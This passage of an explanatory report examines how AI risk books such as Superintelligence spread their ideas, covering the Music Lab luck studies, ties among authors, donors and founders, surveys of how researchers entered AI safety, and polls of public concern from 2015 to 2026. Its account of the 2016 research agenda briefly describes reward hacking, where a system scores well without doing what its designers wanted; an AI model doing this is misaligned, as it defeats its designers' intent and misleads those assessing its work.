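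Van de Rijt found this pattern in the Music Lab data. Downloads followed quality more closely in the second half than in the first in all eight worlds of the first experiment and seven of the eight in the second. *Leading the Herd astray*, a 2008 study by Salganik and Watts with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity ranking partway through, and the false ranking became self-fulfilling for most songs. Even there, van de Rijt found that the best song was again getting more downloads than the worst by the second half. He then ran longer experiments with seven choices between two options, and the better option won every time.

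More recent work partly supports him. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeated the Music Lab design with 13 populations of language models instead of people. Stronger influence made the final results less predictable for most of the models, but unpredictability generally leveled off or fell as choices accumulated. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), people who could see how often others had copied an image produced less varied and at first less creative images, though this may reverse in the long run.

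Van de Rijt limits his claim to settings where people can still easily find the unpopular option, which is often not true of books. Stores may remove a slow-selling new book after as little as a week, according to Sorensen, and newspapers rarely return to a book they ignored at publication. A good book with a bad start may therefore never get the time that Music Lab's better songs had to recover. Online retailers keep old titles available, though, and Barrat's book has had more than a decade to catch up with Bostrom's. It has not, so either the market for books corrects itself poorly or buyers preferred *Superintelligence*.

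### The books and records that are missing

All thirteen books found a publisher or had an author who could publish without one. Nobody knows how many proposals for AI risk books editors rejected. Sorensen cites an estimate that a manuscript sent to a large publisher without an agent faces odds of 15,000 to one.

Rejections can distort comparisons among published books. Imagine 100 proposals from famous authors and 100 from unknown ones, with 20 outstanding proposals in each group. If publishers accept every proposal from the famous authors but only the outstanding ones from the unknowns, 20 of the 100 published books by famous authors will be outstanding, as will all 20 by unknown authors. Fame will then look useless or even harmful among published books, although it made publication five times as likely. The table could understate the value of a platform for this reason.

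Famous books also leave more records. A celebrity's praise for *Superintelligence* appears in dozens of articles and on the publisher's page, while similar praise for *Surviving AI* might exist only in an old post. Some "no" entries in the endorsement column may therefore mean only that nobody recorded the endorsement. Salganik and Watts note that flops are hard to document because people rarely write about them. One of their few examples is the singer Carly Hennessy, whose first album cost MCA Records $2.2 million and sold 378 copies in three months.

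### What luck leaves to explain

In Music Lab, luck means the difference in outcomes between worlds that had the same songs and the same kind of visitors. More knowledge about the songs could not have removed that difference. One can fairly object that the word "luck" explains nothing and merely names causes nobody has found, since even Musk's tweet had causes, but it still identifies the differences that probably have no explanation in the books themselves.

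Luck probably explains the exact order of the better-placed books. *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0*, *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice* all had serious authors, capable publishers and national reviews, so it would be unwise to assume that Bostrom's book sold several times as well as Russell's because of some quality in the text. Luck is a much worse explanation for the gap between those four and a self-published or specialist book, because few stores would have stocked *Surviving AI* even with better luck. It also can't explain why books on AI and jobs did about as well as the leading AI risk books, which suggests that all of them benefited from a general interest in AI.

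Foreign editions are a rough test of how much luck mattered, since each country is a partly separate market. If *Superintelligence* also outsold its rivals in Germany, Japan and Brazil, that would suggest its own qualities explain more of its success. The test would be weak where foreign publishers advertised the book's American fame, and strongest for any translation that came out before Musk's tweet in August 2014 or in a country where the tweet got little attention.

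## How the books spread ideas about AI risk

A book's influence depends on who reads it and whether it changes their minds, as well as on how many copies it sells. Even a book with few readers can matter a great deal if one of them runs a company or gives away money. There are three main accounts of how the AI risk books spread their argument.

The first possibility is that the books persuaded a mass audience directly. If so, public concern about AI should have risen after the bestsellers came out, mostly among people who follow technology, and many AI safety researchers should say they first learned about the subject from a book.

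In the second account, the books persuaded a few prominent people, who passed the warning on. The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld called this the "two-step flow" in *Personal Influence* (1955). The opinion leaders they described were mostly friends, relatives and neighbors, so a billionaire with millions of followers fits the theory only loosely. If this account is right, prominent people acted after reading a book, and public concern followed their statements.

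In the third, an existing network of researchers, donors and founders produced both the books and the endorsements. If this is right, we would expect the endorsers to have known the authors, or shared their worries, before they read the books. We would also expect some endorsers to have given money to the authors' institutes.

### Who knew whom before 2014

Much of the network was older than the books. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote for the Extropy mailing list in the 1990s, and Bostrom's 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* has two chapters by Yudkowsky, one of them on AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, donated to MIRI and helped found both CSER at Cambridge and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Many of the ideas in *Superintelligence* had circulated in this group for years. A critical talk on the website Idle Words calls the book a synthesis of the alarmist view.

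Musk was also worried about AI before *Superintelligence* went on sale. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies, including DeepMind, to keep an eye on a technology that might be dangerous. He may have seen an advance copy of the book by then, but he had invested in DeepMind even earlier. By January 2015 he was an adviser to CSER, according to CSER (2015), though it is unclear when he took the role.

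Barrat interviewed several members of the network for *Our Final Invention*, including Yudkowsky, but he was a reporter with no institute of his own. He seems to have got less help from the network than insiders who made the same argument, as one would expect if the network mattered most.

### Musk's grant, Altman's blog post and OpenAI

Musk's largest early contribution to AI safety was a $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Musk announced the donation after the institute held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico, and the institute then invited researchers to apply for the money. In the announcement, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he cited the opinion of AI researchers as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI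 safety is important". He was referring to the institute's open letter and didn't credit a book. This is only weak evidence that *Superintelligence* had little to do with the gift, because a donor might well prefer to cite a long list of scientists rather than one philosopher.

Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced in July that CSER and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute would share a £1 million grant, paid for by Musk and Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Within a year of Musk's tweet about *Superintelligence*, his money had gone through Tegmark's institute to Bostrom's, as the network account predicts. This doesn't show favoritism, because the competition was open to applicants worldwide and few institutes were working on the subject.

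The evidence that a book influenced a founder is much better for Sam Altman, because he wrote about the book at the time, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In February 2015, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic" and repeated its argument that a machine could wipe people out without malice.

But Altman had other sources. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts*, which reprints both parts of his essay, notes that he published them before OpenAI existed. At the end of the second part, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. He was therefore already talking to people in the network when he recommended the book, and either man could have introduced him to the argument.

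People who accepted that AI was dangerous could still disagree completely about what to do. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015, with themselves as co-chairs. *Superintelligence* may have helped to inspire the company, but the founders were less cautious than some of the book's other readers. OpenAI planned to spread the benefits of AI as broadly as possible. Within a week of the announcement, the blog essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared this plan to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear weapon.

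In a 2023 television interview, Musk explained OpenAI's origin without mentioning a book. He said the company existed because of his arguments with Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for favoring humans over machines. Musk was recalling conversations from about a decade earlier and had since fallen out with OpenAI, so his account deserves less weight than Altman's post. Still, it is a reason not to credit Bostrom with the company just because both founders had praised his book.

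The books' influence on funders is clearest in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's early review of the subject. It singles out the danger Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence* as one that had drawn particular attention and especially detailed arguments. It also borrows the term "high-level machine intelligence" from a survey of researchers that Bostrom had helped organize. Open Philanthropy later became one of the largest funders of AI safety research, so a few readers there may have mattered more than tens of thousands elsewhere.

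### How people came to work on AI safety

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people who worked, or might come to work, on problems it considered important for the long-term future, including AI. About a quarter had first heard ideas about effective altruism or existential risk from a friend, relative or other personal contact. About 4 percent had first met them in a class at school or university, and Open Philanthropy's analyst was surprised that even fewer had first met them through Bostrom's work.

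Bostrom did far better when the survey asked what had helped people most. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* ranks his works among the strongest influences, along with those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Both results make sense if people usually heard about AI risk elsewhere before reading Bostrom. A doctoral student describes this sequence in *interpersonal approaches for x risk education*. He came across *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel by Yudkowsky, then read Yudkowsky's essays, and thought AI alignment was a serious problem. He decided that it was "basically The Problem" only after reading *Superintelligence*.

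Open Philanthropy measured influence in four ways. For one, respondents rated 34 organizations, bodies of writing and discussion groups. Each item earned 1 point for a rating of slight help, 3 for help and 10 for a lot of help, and lost the same number of points for the equivalent levels of harm. Across the measures, organizations received 60 to 70 percent of the credit and written works 20 to 30 percent. The share for written works fell to about 15 percent when the researchers also counted conversations with particular people.

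These figures are rough. The survey grouped Bostrom's works together, so the influence of *Superintelligence* can't be separated from that of his papers. Open Philanthropy surveyed people who seemed likely to do valuable work, which leaves out anyone who read the book and lost interest. Respondents were also explaining what had influenced them years afterward. In a sample of 50, about a fifth named one organization, work or group as most important in one part of the questionnaire and a different one in a later part.

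Larger surveys of effective altruists show that the books that recruited people were mostly not about AI. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 21.5 percent of respondents counted books on effective altruism among the biggest influences on their ability to do good, while 38.7 percent counted personal contacts. *EA Survey 2022* found that, among people who had discovered the movement through a book, Singer's books were by far the most common, followed by MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. Singer and MacAskill write mainly about charity and ethics. But effective altruism later led many people into AI safety, so a book about giving to charity may have recruited more AI researchers than most of the thirteen AI risk books.

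Some newcomers got Bostrom's argument secondhand. Several people in the Open Philanthropy survey had started with the blog Wait But Why, whose long post on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil. The blogger read the book and explained it to a much larger audience, a good example of two-step flow that didn't require a celebrity.

### Readers and research

Bostrom's book quickly reached academics. Brundage, who later worked on policy at OpenAI, submitted his review to the journal *Futures* the week the book was published in the United States. The network also used the book as a source of research questions. MIRI wrote a guide to it, and the weekly posts of the *Superintelligence reading group* summarized each section and suggested topics for further work.

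*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but credits a 2016 technical paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their concerns into a research program. The paper described five problems that engineers could study in existing systems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Its introduction mentioned superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals, but only to argue that researchers didn't need such extreme scenarios to work on accidents. So the research program kept Bostrom's worry about badly specified goals but dropped much of his story about how disaster would happen.

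Later arguments moved further from the book, and many researchers in the field it started no longer use some of its arguments. *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* summarizes a 2019 essay in which Tom Adamczewski pointed out that Bostrom's case relied on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, while in newer arguments even gradual progress leads to trouble.

Yudkowsky's writing was influential despite few sales. His online essays, known as the Sequences, were free to read, and MIRI collected them in 2015 as an e-book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. It never had the readership of *Superintelligence*, yet Yudkowsky's works ranked beside Bostrom's in the Open Philanthropy survey. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a critic of both men, also discussed the e-book alongside *Superintelligence* in a 2015 journal article. There is little sign that *Smarter Than Us* had a similar effect, so a low price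 and close ties to the network were not enough to make a book influential.

*Life 3.0* may be the best example of a widely read book that had little visible effect on research. Tegmark had a large influence, but the conference, the open letter and the grants program all came more than two years before the book. His writing is not among the strongest influences in the Open Philanthropy survey, though its list of 34 may not have included him. Russell's ideas for safer machines had also appeared in technical papers before *Human Compatible*, which mainly explained them to a wider audience. For both men, the book was probably more a result of their influence than a cause of it.

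### Public opinion from 2015 to 2026

If the bestsellers had persuaded the public directly, opinion polls should show it. Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated word for word its question from eight years earlier about how worried people were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Other polls have used different wording. Hot Air's *Poll* (2019), a post on a conservative blog, reports one by Scott Rasmussen; YouGov (2025) compares two of its own; and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is among the most recent.

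| Date | Poll | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2015 | Monmouth University Poll | Adults very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | 44% |
| April 2019 | Rasmussen, in Hot Air | Voters who saw AI as at least somewhat a threat to the human race | 57% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University Poll | Same question as in 2015 | 55% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | Adults very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% |
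| June 2025 | YouGov | Same question as in March | 43% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | People concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

Monmouth's 11-point rise is larger than the margin of error for the difference between the two polls, which is about 6.5 points. The cause is unclear, because *Life 3.0*, *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice* all came out between the polls, and ChatGPT appeared two months before the second one. The 57 percent from 2019 can't be used to show that the whole increase came before ChatGPT, because that poll covered only voters and seems to have counted everyone as either worried or not.

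The size of the change is a better argument against direct persuasion. Eleven percent of American adults is about 28 million people. *Superintelligence* had sold 250,000 copies by the end of 2020. Even if every copy had been sold in the United States and had persuaded ten readers, the book would have changed the minds of only 2.5 million people, or about 1 percent of adults.

The 2015 poll also found that only 28 percent of college graduates were worried, compared with 54 percent of people who had not gone beyond high school, although graduates are surely more likely to buy a dense book from a university press. Concern was about the same among people who had heard a lot about AI (44 percent), a little (42 percent) or nothing (47 percent). The books may still have had some effect, because graduates might have worried even less without them. But most of the concern in 2015 must have come from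 elsewhere, and films are an obvious candidate.

News about AI doesn't fully explain the increase in concern either. In 2023, Monmouth again found similar levels of concern among people who had followed the news closely and people who had not. If ChatGPT caused the increase, it apparently did so by changing the general mood, even among people who paid little attention to AI.

More recent changes in public concern have little to do with the books of 2013–2020. Concern in YouGov's polls rose six points in three months of 2025, before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, though a change that small could be partly noise. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026 among liberals, but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. This split looks more like the effect of party politics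 than of a book.

Prominent people may have had more effect. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) links a September poll, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, to recent warnings from industry figures. Some of them had read Bostrom or belonged to the same network, so his argument may have reached the public through them. But by 2026 they could also point to far more capable systems, and could have given the same warnings without his influence.

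The public does not fully share the books' views. A computer scientist at Quinnipiac said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is much less than Yudkowsky and Soares asked for.

### Did wealthy patrons carry the idea?

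Some critics think money did more than argument to spread the fear of superintelligence. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes AI safety as an insular community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and overlapping sources of funding. It draws on the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who argued in 2024 that the field's ideas can be traced through transhumanism and related beliefs to the eugenics movement. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association early in his career, which gives their argument some support.

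The critics are right that patrons mattered. James Martin paid to start the institute that gave Bostrom the position and the time to write *Superintelligence*, and Musk's money helped the institute grow. Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments online for more than a decade, but they became international news only when Musk, a famous businessman, repeated them.

Patronage is a poor explanation for the differences between the books, though. MIRI had wealthy donors in 2014 and still could not find many readers for *Smarter Than Us*. Musk praised Barrat as well as Bostrom. Patrons have to become interested in a cause before they fund it, so the arguments may have come before the money. Open Philanthropy's review discussed Bostrom's reasoning in detail, and Altman had no obvious financial motive to recommend Bostrom's book in February 2015. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) examines the quarrel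 between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study existential risk. It accepts that financial interests contribute to the quarrel but calls it simplistic to blame them alone.

Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that people formed opinions about superintelligence too quickly, that many senior intellectuals didn't know the recent work, and that they tended to reduce a complex new idea to a familiar cliché. Some critics did respond that way. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom quotes Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". But the profile also reports that many prominent AI researchers, who surely knew the technology, found Bostrom's views implausible.

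### Did the books distract from present harms?

The other common criticism is that the books drew attention away from damage AI was already doing. Researchers were making this objection by 2015, when the *New Yorker* profile appeared. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a more recent version, that effective altruism's focus on speculative disasters takes time and regulation away from problems such as discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. It also objects to how questions were framed in a survey where half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5 percent or more.

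Defenders can reply that the two sets of problems overlap. A program that scores defendants unfairly and a superintelligence with the wrong goal both pursue something other than what people wanted. Christian made this connection in *The Alignment Problem*. *Mind the Gap!* looks for ways to bring the two research communities together.

Among the public, at least, worry about extinction hasn't replaced other worries about AI. Monmouth found that 72 percent of Americans expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy in 2015 and 73 percent did in 2023, while concern about human extinction rose by 11 points. Between March and June 2025, YouGov found that the shares of people very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity each rose by about five points, along with the six-point rise for extinction.

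Polls can't show whether research money or lawmakers' attention moved from one problem to the other, and the critics have a better case there. *Whose Safety?* argues that the field's concern with catastrophe has shaped the safety policies of the leading AI companies, which wrote them internally without consulting the communities their systems affect. If that is right, the ideas in these books have influenced a few companies' rules more than the books' sales would suggest, and the people most exposed to AI's present harms had little say in those rules.
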